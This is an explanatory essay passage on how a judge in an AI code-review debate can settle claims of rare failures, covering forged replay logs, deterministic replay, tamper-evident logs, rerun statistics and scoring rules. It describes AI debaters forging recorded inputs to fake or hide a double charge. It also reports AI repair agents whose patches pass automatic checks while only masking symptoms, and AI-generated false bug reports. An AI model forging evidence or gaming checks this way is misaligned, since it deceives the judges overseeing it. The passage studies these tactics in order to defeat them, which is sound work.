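4. It gives the finished log to the judge and says that the disk on its test machine really did fail.

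The replay runs smoothly and ends in a double charge. The program file is the right one, and every step follows from the one before. Even if the judge's own disk works perfectly, that doesn't expose the lie, because the replay never uses that disk.

The tools for such a forgery already exist, although researchers built them for testing. Moore, Cappos and colleagues, in *Charting a Course Through Uncertain Environments*, modified rr to replay programs with altered system-call results. In the simplest case, they change a single value, for example so that a file read returns −1. They found more than 60 bugs this way. Meng, Duck and Roychoudhury (2024), in *Program Environment Fuzzing*, also edit recorded inputs and replay the program. When the program departs from the recording, their tool supplies plausible results for the program's later system calls. The tool found 33 previously unknown bugs,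 and developers confirmed 24 of them.

These were real bugs even though the inputs that revealed them never occurred. Meng and colleagues require only that some real environment could produce each input, because otherwise the tool would report crashes that nobody could experience. The same standard applies to a universal requirement in a debate. If the specification said the queue must survive disk errors, the critic's altered recording would prove a bug even though the disk had never failed.

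What a made-up log proves therefore depends on which entry the critic changes:

| What the critic changes | Result of the replay | What the judge can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Thread schedule of the original queue | two charges | the code has a bug, because the operating system may choose this schedule |
| Thread schedule of the repaired queue | one charge | the recording doesn't support the allegation |
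| Result of saving the receipt | two charges | the code has a bug only if it must cope with disk errors |
| Database's answer to worker B's claim | two charges | no bug, if the database guarantees that only one claim succeeds |
| Clock reading in the speed test | a slow run | nothing about the code's real speed |

The proposer cannot defend the original queue by accusing an honest critic of forging the log, because even an invented log would show a permitted run that charges the customer twice.

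For a rate requirement, one recorded failure proves as little as one failing seed. In the speed test, the result also depends on clock readings recorded in the log. The critic can make a fast run look slow by changing two of those readings, and the proposer can make a slow run look fast, so the judge has to time the runs itself.

### Systems that leave less to forge

A debater can forge only what the recorder treats as an outside input. If the database runs as a separate, unrecorded program, the recorder logs its answers as inputs, and the critic can change "already claimed" to "claimed". If the recording includes the database too, the replay reruns the database's code, which returns "already claimed" again, so the log contains no database answer for the critic to change.

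Deterministic-execution systems generate the hidden inputs instead of recording them. Meta's Hermit sits between a program and the Linux operating system. It supplies a clock that advances only as the program does, and uses seeds to generate random numbers and the thread schedule. Meta guarantees that a program without outside network connections then runs identically on any machine. The critic can hand over the program, settings and seeds, and the judge can generate the run without trusting a log. More than 90% of Meta's test programs work under Hermit.

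Hermit can also narrow down the cause of a failure. It starts with one schedule that passes and one that fails, then tries schedules in between until it finds a passing and a failing schedule that differ only in the order of two neighbouring events. In the original job queue, those events would be A's write and B's check. The judge can look at those two lines without understanding the rest of the run.

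The company Antithesis runs a group of programs inside one simulated computer, with a simulated network and simulated storage. In *So you think you want to write a deterministic hypervisor?*, Pshenichkin explains how hard it was to make the simulation exact. The engineers wanted to drive the simulated clock by counting instructions, but the processor's counter was wrong for about one instruction in a trillion. A fast core executes a trillion instructions in several minutes, so the engineers had to work around the error.

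These systems make false inputs easier to spot but do not rule them out. If the critic configures the simulated disk to fail, it also fails in the judge's run. But the setting is visible, so the proposer can challenge it like any other injected fault.

### Logs that a debater can't change later

A debater who hears the other side's objections may want to alter its recording to answer them. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, describe a log that makes such changes detectable. They run the software inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, and link the log entries with a hash function. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. For entry number i, the fingerprint is:

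h(i) = H( h(i−1), s(i), t(i), H(c(i)) )

Here H is the hash function, s is the entry's sequence number, t its type and c its content. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so changing any entry changes every later fingerprint. The machine also signs its latest fingerprint and attaches it to each message it sends, so the recipients hold signed copies that an edited log will no longer match.

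An auditor checks the log against these signatures and then replays it on a trusted copy of the software. If the replay sends different messages from those in the log, something was wrong with the original machine. Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on the online shooting game Counter-Strike. They examined 26 real cheats and concluded that an audit would expose all of them. They ran four of the cheats, and audits exposed all four. Logging lowered the game's frame rate by 13% and produced about 148 megabytes an hour after compression. An audit took roughly as long as the game.

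The audit checks a player's computer against a trusted copy of the game, so it approves a run with a bug if the trusted copy has the same bug. In a code review, the judge suspects the code and wants to see the bug. If a recorded run charges a customer twice and passes the audit, it shows that the code does this when it receives the recorded inputs.

The signatures don't show that those inputs were true. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that a machine can record false information that makes the replay look correct. Of the 26 cheats, 22 might escape detection if someone redesigned them. For example, a program that aims the player's gun could run on a second computer and send fake mouse movements to the first. The log would then contain the fake movements with valid signatures.

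How much this matters in the job queue depends on where each input comes from:

- If someone independent runs the database and signs its answers, the critic can't forge them. In most debates, though, the critic would run the database itself.
- The disk is part of the virtual machine, so the auditor's copy works out what the disk should return. A made-up disk error should cause a mismatch.
- The clock remains open to forgery. If a worker's claim expires after an hour, the critic can move the clock forward by an hour, and worker B will take a job that worker A is still handling.

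Devices that sign their own readings would partly solve this problem. Without them, a signed log mainly stops the critic from later changing its account of the run. The critic has to send the judge a signed fingerprint of the log when the run happens, because otherwise it could spend a week forging the log before signing it.

### Finding the first disagreement

Replaying a 2-second test is easy for the judge, but some runs are too large to repeat, such as training a big AI model. Refereed delegation lets a weak referee settle a dispute about such a run between two parties who both carried it out. In a code-review debate, the judge would be the referee:

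1. Both debaters run the same program on the same inputs. At 100 evenly spaced points, each saves a hash of the program's complete state.
2. The judge compares the two lists and finds the first point at which the hashes differ.
3. The debaters repeat only the stretch just before that point and save 100 new hashes within it. They continue until the stretch is a single step.
4. The judge reruns that step from the last state on which both debaters agreed.

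For a run of a million steps, this takes three rounds, and the judge executes one step. Both debaters started that step from the same state, so at most one of their results can be right. An honest debater has computed every step correctly and can't lose, so the judge gets the right answer if at least one debater is honest. As with the debate protocols that check one step, this works only if the run has a single correct course. For the job queue, both debaters would need a tool like Hermit to keep the schedule fixed.

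Refereed delegation doesn't expose the forged disk error. If both debaters replay the critic's log, they get the same states and the same double charge, so the judge finds no disagreement. The method settles what a program computes from given inputs, and the debaters have to agree on those inputs beforehand.

Two competing debaters can save the judge many runs. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a judge who compares two AI models with the help of two competing parties. The parties look up all the necessary values, and if they disagree on any, the judge checks one of those values and then relies on the party that had it right. If the job queue were deterministic for a given seed, the judge could pick 6,000 seeds and have each debater report which ones cause a double charge. If the reports differ on seed 4,117, the judge runs that seed, which takes 2 seconds, instead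 of running all 6,000, which would take 3.3 hours.

The shortcut assumes that one debater is honest. If both lie, but about different seeds, the judge may check a seed the critic is right about and then accept the critic's lies about others. Canetti and colleagues say that such protocols often seem to keep working when both sides are strategic but have opposite goals, though their definition doesn't cover this case.

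### What exact agreement costs

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies refereed delegation to machine learning. The referee finds the training step at which two runs diverge, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as one matrix multiplication. It reruns only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If each party saves 20 checkpoints per round, each repeats less than 6% of the training during a dispute.

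All this requires honest parties to get the same result down to the last bit, and normally they don't. Computers round decimal numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so a program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0, but it gets 1 if it subtracts first. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that they add at the same time, and different processor models split them differently.

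Even a tiny difference of this kind changes the hash completely. Two honest debaters with different graphics processors would appear to disagree, and the judge would rerun the operation on its own processor and wrongly conclude that at least one of them had lied.

Arun and colleagues prevent this with RepOps, a library that always adds numbers in the same order. It computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one at a time. This makes programs slower. The introduction to *Verde* puts the extra time for large matrix multiplications at under 30%, but the paper's later benchmarks show about 35% on one graphics processor and 60–70% on another.

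Whole models vary more. In the table, the last column counts two complete training runs, one by each party, and compares their cost with one ordinary run:

| Model | Graphics processor | Extra time to use the model | Extra time to train it | Cost of two training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% | 3.3 times |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% | 9.5 times |
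| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) | 4.5 times |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% | 8.2 times |

This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof that a party ran the program correctly, which requires at least 10,000 times as much computation as the run itself. But RepOps supports only one graphics processor per party, while companies train large models on many. The referee will also accept a wrong result if all the parties are dishonest.

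### Honest evidence that a recording rule shuts out

A judge could refuse to consider any intermittent failure without a recording. This would stop a critic from winning with a pasted log, but it would also exclude several kinds of honest evidence.

Some failures disappear when someone tries to record them. rr runs all threads on one processor core, which changes their timing, and O'Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that this hides some bugs. They added a "chaos mode" that switches threads more randomly and brings many of these bugs back. But rr can't record failures in which one core sees another core's writes in an unexpected order, because it uses only one core. *OmniLink* (2026) reports the same limitation. A critic who saw such a failure on an ordinary machine could report it honestly and still be unable to produce a recording.

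Hardware faults can prevent a recording from replaying correctly, which is a problem for both sides. Suppose a faulty memory chip changes one bit in the original queue's record of a job, so that worker B sees a taken job as free. rr doesn't save ordinary reads from memory, because working memory would return the same values in the replay. When the run is replayed on a good chip, worker B finds the job taken and moves on, and the run no longer matches the log. The critic's honest recording then looks forged, and a proposer who correctly blames the chip can't use the recording to prove it.

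The recorder also has to support the software and the judge's machine. According to a 2026 report on Red Hat Bugzilla, the latest packaged version of rr failed on programs with several threads under Fedora 43, a version of Linux, although building rr from its current source code fixed this. Undo's commercial tool can replay a recording only on processors that divide memory into blocks no larger than those on the original machine. Antithesis accepts only software that runs in containers (self-contained packages) on x86 processors, and customers have to replace any service that doesn't with an imitation. A bug in how the job queue responds to the real payment service could easily fail to appear when the queue runs with an imitation.

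The greatest loss is probably failures that occur only in production, where usually nobody is recording. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 43% of developers said they spend between 10% and 25% of their time on such errors. A company could record its billing system constantly, but this would slow the system to perhaps two thirds of its normal speed and put customers' payment details in the logs. Haeberlen and colleagues let an auditor remove parts of the machine's saved state before showing the evidence to others, but only parts that the replay doesn't need, so any payment details it does need would have to stay.

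The best evidence of a double charge in production may be a customer's bank statement with two payments for the same job. Neither debater wrote it, and the judge can ask the bank whether it is genuine. However, it doesn't show which threads ran when, and nobody can replay it.

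## Which rerun and scoring rules stop both tactics without shutting out real failures?

Three rules work best together. The critic has to state the failure rate and the conditions before the judge reruns anything. Once the judge has seen the failure, the proposer has to name a cause and show that removing it stops the failure. If a claim would take too many runs to check, the judge marks it "unresolved" and neither debater gains from it. In the job queue, these rules stop nearly all false allegations and false dismissals, but the critic gets no credit for real failures too rare for the judge to see.

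### Two kinds of error

A rule can err by accepting a false allegation or by rejecting a real failure. The table gives estimates of both errors for the job queue. In the second column, the proposer has repaired the queue and the critic invents a double charge. In the third column, the queue still has the fault, which charges a customer twice in 1 of 2,000 runs. An honest critic saw this happen once but kept only an ordinary log.

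| Rule | Chance of accepting the invented failure | Chance of rejecting the real failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe any detailed allegation | 100% | 0% | a critic can defeat any program |
| No seed or recording, no credit | 0%, unless the critic forges a recording | 100% | shuts out critics who weren't recording |
| Five reruns | 0% | 99.75% | catches only frequent failures |
| As many reruns as the critic's stated rate and environment require | 0% | 5% | a very low rate needs too many runs |
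| Proposer must name a cause and show that removing it stops the failure | 100% if the rule applies before the judge has seen a failure, 0% if after | low, if the judge also tests the critic's explanation | an honest proposer may not find the cause |
| "Unresolved" if nobody can check the claim | 0% | 0% | the judge still has to decide what to do with the code |

The zeros in the second column assume that the test has no other reason to fail.

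DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a US government competition for AI systems that find and repair security flaws, tried a rule like "no recording, no credit" and partly dropped it. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that in the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before it could earn credit for repairing it. This disadvantaged systems that were good at repairs but weak at finding flaws. For the final in August 2025, the organisers tested every repair against the proofs from all teams, so a system could earn credit for repairing a flaw it had never triggered. One program had the same memory error in five places, and three systems repaired some of these without a proof for them.

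A debate judge could apply this idea by letting a critic who can't reproduce the double charge submit a repair instead, such as checking and claiming the job in one step. If the proposer accepts the repair, nobody needs to find out whether the failure happened.

### A fixed number of reruns

Five reruns expose the job queue's fault about 0.25% of the time. Chromium's rule that any pass cancels a failure is no better for rare faults.

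The AI Cyber Challenge used a larger fixed number of runs. A team proved a flaw by submitting an input that crashed the program, and the organisers ran it 100 times by default. The official guide, AIxCC (2025), required proofs to "reliably reproduce the crash". A proof that failed this test scored nothing and lowered the team's accuracy. The guide had no category for proofs that might be real.

A hundred runs would expose the job queue's fault only 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of being exposed, a fault has to appear in about 3% of runs. A hundred runs are probably enough for a competition in which most crashes depend on the input, but that limit would shut out nearly all honest critics of the job queue.

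Some teams rejected their own real findings because they ran even fewer checks. One flaw in systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second execution. According to Zhang and colleagues, systems that ran each proof once before submitting it discarded valid proofs of this flaw.

### Commit first, then rerun

A better rule lets the critic's own claim determine the number of reruns. Before the judge runs anything, the critic writes down:

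- the failure rate, such as 1 in 2,000
- the environment, including the hardware, software versions and load, ideally as a script that the judge can run
- the symptom, such as "expected 1 charge, found 2"
- whether each run starts afresh or follows straight on from the last

The judge then does enough runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at the stated rate, which means 6,000 runs for a rate of 1 in 2,000. If the critic invented the failure, all 6,000 runs pass and the judge rejects the claim. The critic can't say that it meant 1 in 20,000, or that the machine should have been busy, because it committed to the failure rate and the machine's load in advance.

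The critic has to name the symptom because the test may also fail for harmless reasons. Suppose it times out in 1 of 1,000 runs. In 6,000 runs, the judge will almost certainly see a timeout, which a dishonest critic could present as the promised failure. So if the critic named double charges as the symptom, the judge should count only those.

An honest critic that saw one failure in 2,000 runs may not know the failure rate. The cautious formula that Kim and colleagues used for Qiskit gives an estimate of about 1 in 11,000, so the judge would need about 34,000 runs, which would take about 19 hours.

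The judge also needs a cap on reruns. If a critic commits to a failure rate of 1 in a million, checking it would take 3 million runs, or 69 days on one machine. A judge with a cap of 60,000 runs doesn't start, and the claim stays unresolved. The critic can honestly stay under the cap by making the failure more frequent. For example, it can add a delay between the check and the write and commit to a double charge in every run, which the judge can check in a few runs.

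Google uses a different kind of commitment in kernelCTF, a programme that pays researchers for breaking into the Linux kernel. The researcher attacks Google's server and steals a secret called a flag. If the flaw has no fix yet, the researcher submits the flag and a hash of the attack code, and reveals the code later. This keeps the details from Google until a fix exists, and the hash stops the researcher from swapping the code before then.

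A judge could similarly give the critic time on a machine the judge controls. The critic could run the agreed test there as often as it likes, at its own expense, and one double charge in the judge's log would confirm the claim. This works for universal requirements, where the number of attempts doesn't matter, but for a rate requirement the judge has to count every run.

### Why the reruns must be independent

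The figure of 6,000 assumes independent runs, but repeated runs on one idle machine all share the conditions that hide the fault.

Take the earlier example, in which the original job queue fails in 1 of 200 runs on a busy machine and 1 of 20,000 on an idle one, and suppose the company's machines are busy a tenth of the time. The average failure rate is then about 1 in 1,800, so a critic could fairly commit to 1 in 2,000. The judge's chance of seeing the fault in 6,000 runs depends heavily on how it spreads them:

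| How the judge does 6,000 runs | Chance of seeing a double charge |
|---|---|
| All on an idle machine | 26% |
| All in one session, under whatever load the machine happens to have | 33% |
| 60 batches of 100, at different times on different machines | 93% |
| Every run at a separate random time | 96% |

A judge who does all the runs in one session would reject this real fault two times out of three, while believing the risk was only 5%. Splitting the runs into 60 batches takes no more computing time and almost eliminates the problem. Kim and colleagues recommend checking whether failures cluster by time or batch before relying on a rerun budget.

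The runs also have to be independent of the debaters. A critic who supplies the machine could tamper with it, and a proposer could choose one on which the fault rarely appears. If the judge can't set up the critic's environment, for example because it requires the company's live billing system, the claim should stay unresolved.

Starting every run from a clean state can hide a fault too. The systemd flaw needed something left over from the first execution, so a judge who wiped the machine after each run would never have seen it. The critic therefore has to say how the runs should start. The judge can still make the batches independent by wiping the machine between batches instead of between runs.

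### Stopping early

The judge can stop after confirming one double charge, because that settles the dispute. For a real fault that occurs in 1 in 2,000 runs, this takes about 1,900 runs on average, or just over an hour. The judge has to complete all 6,000 planned runs only if the claim is invented or a real fault happens not to appear sooner.

For a rate requirement, the judge can use sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. After each run, the judge updates a ratio that compares how well the two sides' claims predict the results so far. Suppose the critic says that 20% of jobs are slow and the proposer says 2%:

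1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. A slow run is ten times as likely under the critic's claim, so it multiplies the ratio by 10.
3. A fast run has a chance of 80% under the critic's claim and 98% under the proposer's, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82.
4. The judge stops and accepts the critic's claim if the ratio reaches 19, or the proposer's if it falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of either error to about 5%.

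The critic wins if two of the first ten runs are slow, and the proposer wins if the first 15 runs are all fast. If the true rate of slow runs is 20%, the test ends within ten runs 62% of the time. If it is 2%, the test ends after exactly 15 runs 74% of the time. A judge who fixed the number of runs in advance would need about 30 for similar accuracy. But if the true rate is around 8%, neither claim fits well and the test can take many more runs, so sequential testing also needs a cap on the number of runs.

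The debaters must not decide when the reruns stop. Suppose the company allows 5% of jobs to be slow, the code is slow in 2%, and the critic can end the count at any time. There is a 32% chance that at least one of the first 19 runs is slow, and right after the first slow run the observed share is above 5%. A proposer could likewise ask to stop during a lucky streak.

### When the proposer has to explain

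The proposer should have to name a cause only after the judge has seen the failure. A proposer who has repaired the queue can't remove the cause of a double charge that never happens, so if the judge demanded an explanation for every allegation, a dishonest critic would always win.

Once the judge has seen a customer charged twice, the burden of proof can fairly move to the proposer, who knows the code best. If the proposer can't pass the remove-the-cause test, the failure counts against the code. This rule will sometimes reject correct code because nobody can find the fault in a badly written test, but the proposer can then rewrite the test and try again.

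The judge should also check that the proposer removed the cause and didn't just hide the symptom. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents, using models from 2025, repair flaws from the competition. Of the repairs that passed every automatic check, human reviewers judged 38% wrong for one agent and 46% for the other. Some repairs stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit on the number of rounds, while others fixed only the path the crash had taken. The competing systems with the most accurate repairs still got 16–21% wrong, apart from one that submitted few and made no mistakes. The accurate systems used different checks, such as testing each repair against several proofs, running random tests on the repaired program or having a language model review the result. A debate judge can test a repair against several proofs by running it under every failing schedule the critic has found.

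The software company Splunk applies a similar burden of proof to security reports. Its AI reviewers need positive proof before they can call a report a false positive, according to Splunk's *AI scales bug bounty reports, product knowledge scales triage*. Two reviewers work separately, and if they still disagree or lack proof, the system doesn't post a verdict.

### What "unresolved" should mean

An unresolved claim needs a record and an expiry date, or the judge will soon have a long list of allegations that nobody reviews. Syzbot already handles Linux crashes this way. It continuously runs the kernel with semi-random requests and emails the developers when something crashes. It tries to include a program that repeats the crash, but often can't. Google's documentation lists reasons for this that would also apply to an honest critic, such as subtle races between threads, state accumulated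 over many earlier operations, and coincidence.

syzbot reports these crashes anyway, and adds similar later crashes to the same entry. It also retests its reproducing programs every 100 days and withdraws those that no longer work. If the crashes have stopped and no working program is left, syzbot closes the entry, according to Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making syzbot reports more developer-friendly*, a set of slides from 2022. Messages on the syzkaller mailing list show that it was still closing bugs automatically in March 2026. An automatic closure means only that nobody has seen the crash lately, so a race that appears once a year could be closed while the fault remains.

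Results from the AI Cyber Challenge suggest that refusing to rule without proof can leave most reports undecided, and that a judge who waits for proof can still make mistakes. The organisers sent the teams 13 reports of possible flaws, 8 of them true, and asked whether each was correct. None included a crashing input. Trail of Bits' system answered only when it had a matching proof of its own, so it ruled on just one report, correctly. Team Atlanta's system used the same approach and ruled on eight, but it wrongly matched proofs to two false reports. Two systems that mainly let a language model decide got 10 and 9 of the 13 right. With so few reports, the comparison is only suggestive.

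The company could use the code while watching for the alleged failure, instead of blocking the code or ignoring an unresolved claim. In the job queue, the billing system could hold any second charge for the same job until a person approves it. Workers compete for jobs 100,000 times a day, so the live system would reach 3 million contests in 30 days, without the 69 days of testing. If the system catches a second charge, the critic was right. If it catches none in 30 days, the judge can reject the claimed failure rate of 1 in a million, with the usual 5% risk of error, and close the claim. This works because the company can catch a double charge before it does any harm, so it would be a poor way to check for a fault that destroys data.

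### Who gains from each verdict?

Suppose the critic scores +1 if the judge confirms the failure, 0 if it stays unresolved and −1 if all the planned runs pass. The proposer scores the opposite. With a cap of 60,000 runs, the critic can expect the following:

| The failure | Rate the critic commits to | Likely verdict | Critic's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 | confirmed 95% of the time | +0.90 |
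| Real, 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 | confirmed 53% of the time | +0.06 |
| Real, 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | almost always confirmed | +1.00 |
| Invented | 1 in 2,000 | refuted | −1 |
| Invented | 1 in a million | unresolved | 0 |
| Real, 1 in a million | 1 in a million | unresolved | 0 |

A critic gains nothing by inventing a failure that nobody can check. An honest critic does best to commit to a failure rate somewhat below its estimate. This adds little work for the judge if the failure is real, because the judge stops at the first double charge, which comes after about 2,000 runs on average, even if the budget is 30,000.

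The last two rows are the weak point. A real failure that occurs once in a million runs scores no higher than an invented one, so training on these scores gives a critic no reason to report it. A small reward for unresolved claims wouldn't help. If each one scored +0.1, a critic could collect that reward on every correct program by alleging a one-in-a-million failure. The judge could instead reward the critic later, if the failure appears in live use, but this may be too slow for training.

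The penalty's size also affects honest critics. With these scores, a critic who knows the rate should allege a failure only if it is at least 53% sure that the failure is real. If a refuted claim lost the critic 3 points instead of 1, it would have to be 79% sure. Larger penalties stop more bluffs, but they also deter more honest critics who have seen one strange failure and aren't certain what it was.

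The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) used a much gentler penalty. It multiplied a team's score on each program by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team with nine accurate submissions and one bad one kept 99.99% of its points. With half its submissions wrong, it lost 6%, and with 90% wrong, it lost 66%. This let teams take an occasional risk but penalized them for submitting many bad guesses. Theori's system lost 16.3 points to this penalty after bursts of invalid submissions on a few programs, and finished 8.7 points behind second place.

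The same formula wouldn't deter a liar in a single debate. A critic who makes one claim and can't reproduce it has no points to lose, so it scores 0, the same as a critic who says nothing. A separate rule would transfer better. If a team's proof was reproducible but revealed a fault in the test program instead of the software, the team earned nothing and its accuracy didn't suffer. A critic who honestly reports a failure that turns out to be the test's fault should also score 0, not −1.

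### Should severe faults get easier treatment?

If the rules accepted weaker evidence for more serious alleged harms, on the grounds that missing a double charge is worse than missing a misaligned button, the critic would exaggerate the harm. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used data transfer program, has seen such exaggeration in security reports. LWN, a Linux news site, quotes him as saying that "every report is labeled critical".

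Severity should instead affect the maximum number of times the judge runs the test. The judge can see from the specification that double charges are forbidden and raise the cap from 60,000 runs to 600,000, which would take 3.3 hours on 100 machines. The critic still scores nothing unless the failure appears, so exaggerating the harm only makes the test more thorough.

A security flaw's ordinary failure rate can be a poor guide to the harm it could do. *Playing for Keaps* (2022), a study of attacks on the Linux kernel, warns that busy developers may put off fixing flaws that seem hard to trigger reliably, which gives skilled attackers time to use them. The study develops ways to make such attacks more reliable. An attacker can do the same, or keep trying, so a flaw that works once in 2,000 attempts may still be serious.

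Google's kernelCTF pays a separate bonus for reliable attacks. In one version of its rules, a researcher could earn $21,337 for stealing the flag and another $10,000 if the attack worked in at least 90% of runs. On a server with extra defences that rely on chance, attacks had to work at least 70% of the time to earn anything, because one lucky success wouldn't show that the attacker had beaten the defences.

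### Bug bounties after the flood of AI reports

Companies that pay strangers to report security flaws have had to choose among similar rules since AI made false reports easy to write. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes how some companies suspended their programmes because they received so many inaccurate and made-up reports.

GitHub kept its programme but asked for more proof. Its *Raising the bar* requires a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. Researchers may use AI if they check its output, and ineligible reports can damage their reputation on the platform. These rules should stop most invented reports. But GitHub doesn't state how often a demonstration has to work, so an employee who runs a demonstration of a rare race between threads only once or twice would probably reject a real flaw.

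curl removed the reward instead. *The pressure*, on daniel.haxx.se, and Stenberg's earlier posts there tell the story. From 2019, curl's bounty programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. In most years, over 15% of reports were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. The programme ended on January 31, 2026, partly to remove the incentive to make things up.

Curl's bug bounty had no effective penalty for being wrong. A reporter who was right 5% of the time could expect to earn 5% of the reward per report, and AI had made reports almost effortless to write. A penalty as large as the reward would have stopped this, but it would also have deterred reporters who were right 15% of the time, which was normal in curl's good years. A deposit of a tenth of the reward, which the reporter loses if the report is wrong, would deter the less accurate reporters and still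 leave the others a profit. On average, a reporter who is right 15% of the time would gain 6.5% of the reward per report, while one who is right 5% of the time would lose 4.5%.

Cohen wrote *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* after his company spent a lot of engineering time on worthless reports. Stenberg decided against charging reporters. International payments and refunds are a burden, and a fee would keep out some people who have found real flaws.

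AI debaters can lose points without any of these payment problems, but the loss has to affect the model's later behaviour. Stenberg tried banning people who sent in AI-written reports, but found that they could open a new account the next day. A −1 works on a critic if its developers use the score in training. If they don't, earlier penalties have no effect on new copies of the model, and the judge has to rely on the rerun rules alone.

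Removing the money seemed to work at first, because far fewer reports came in. But by the middle of 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. These reports were detailed and better than ever before, and the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities halfway through one release cycle. Better AI tools probably explain much of this change, and curl also switched reporting platforms twice, so we can't tell how much the missing reward contributed. Stenberg now spends nearly all his working days checking reports and fixing the problems they identify.
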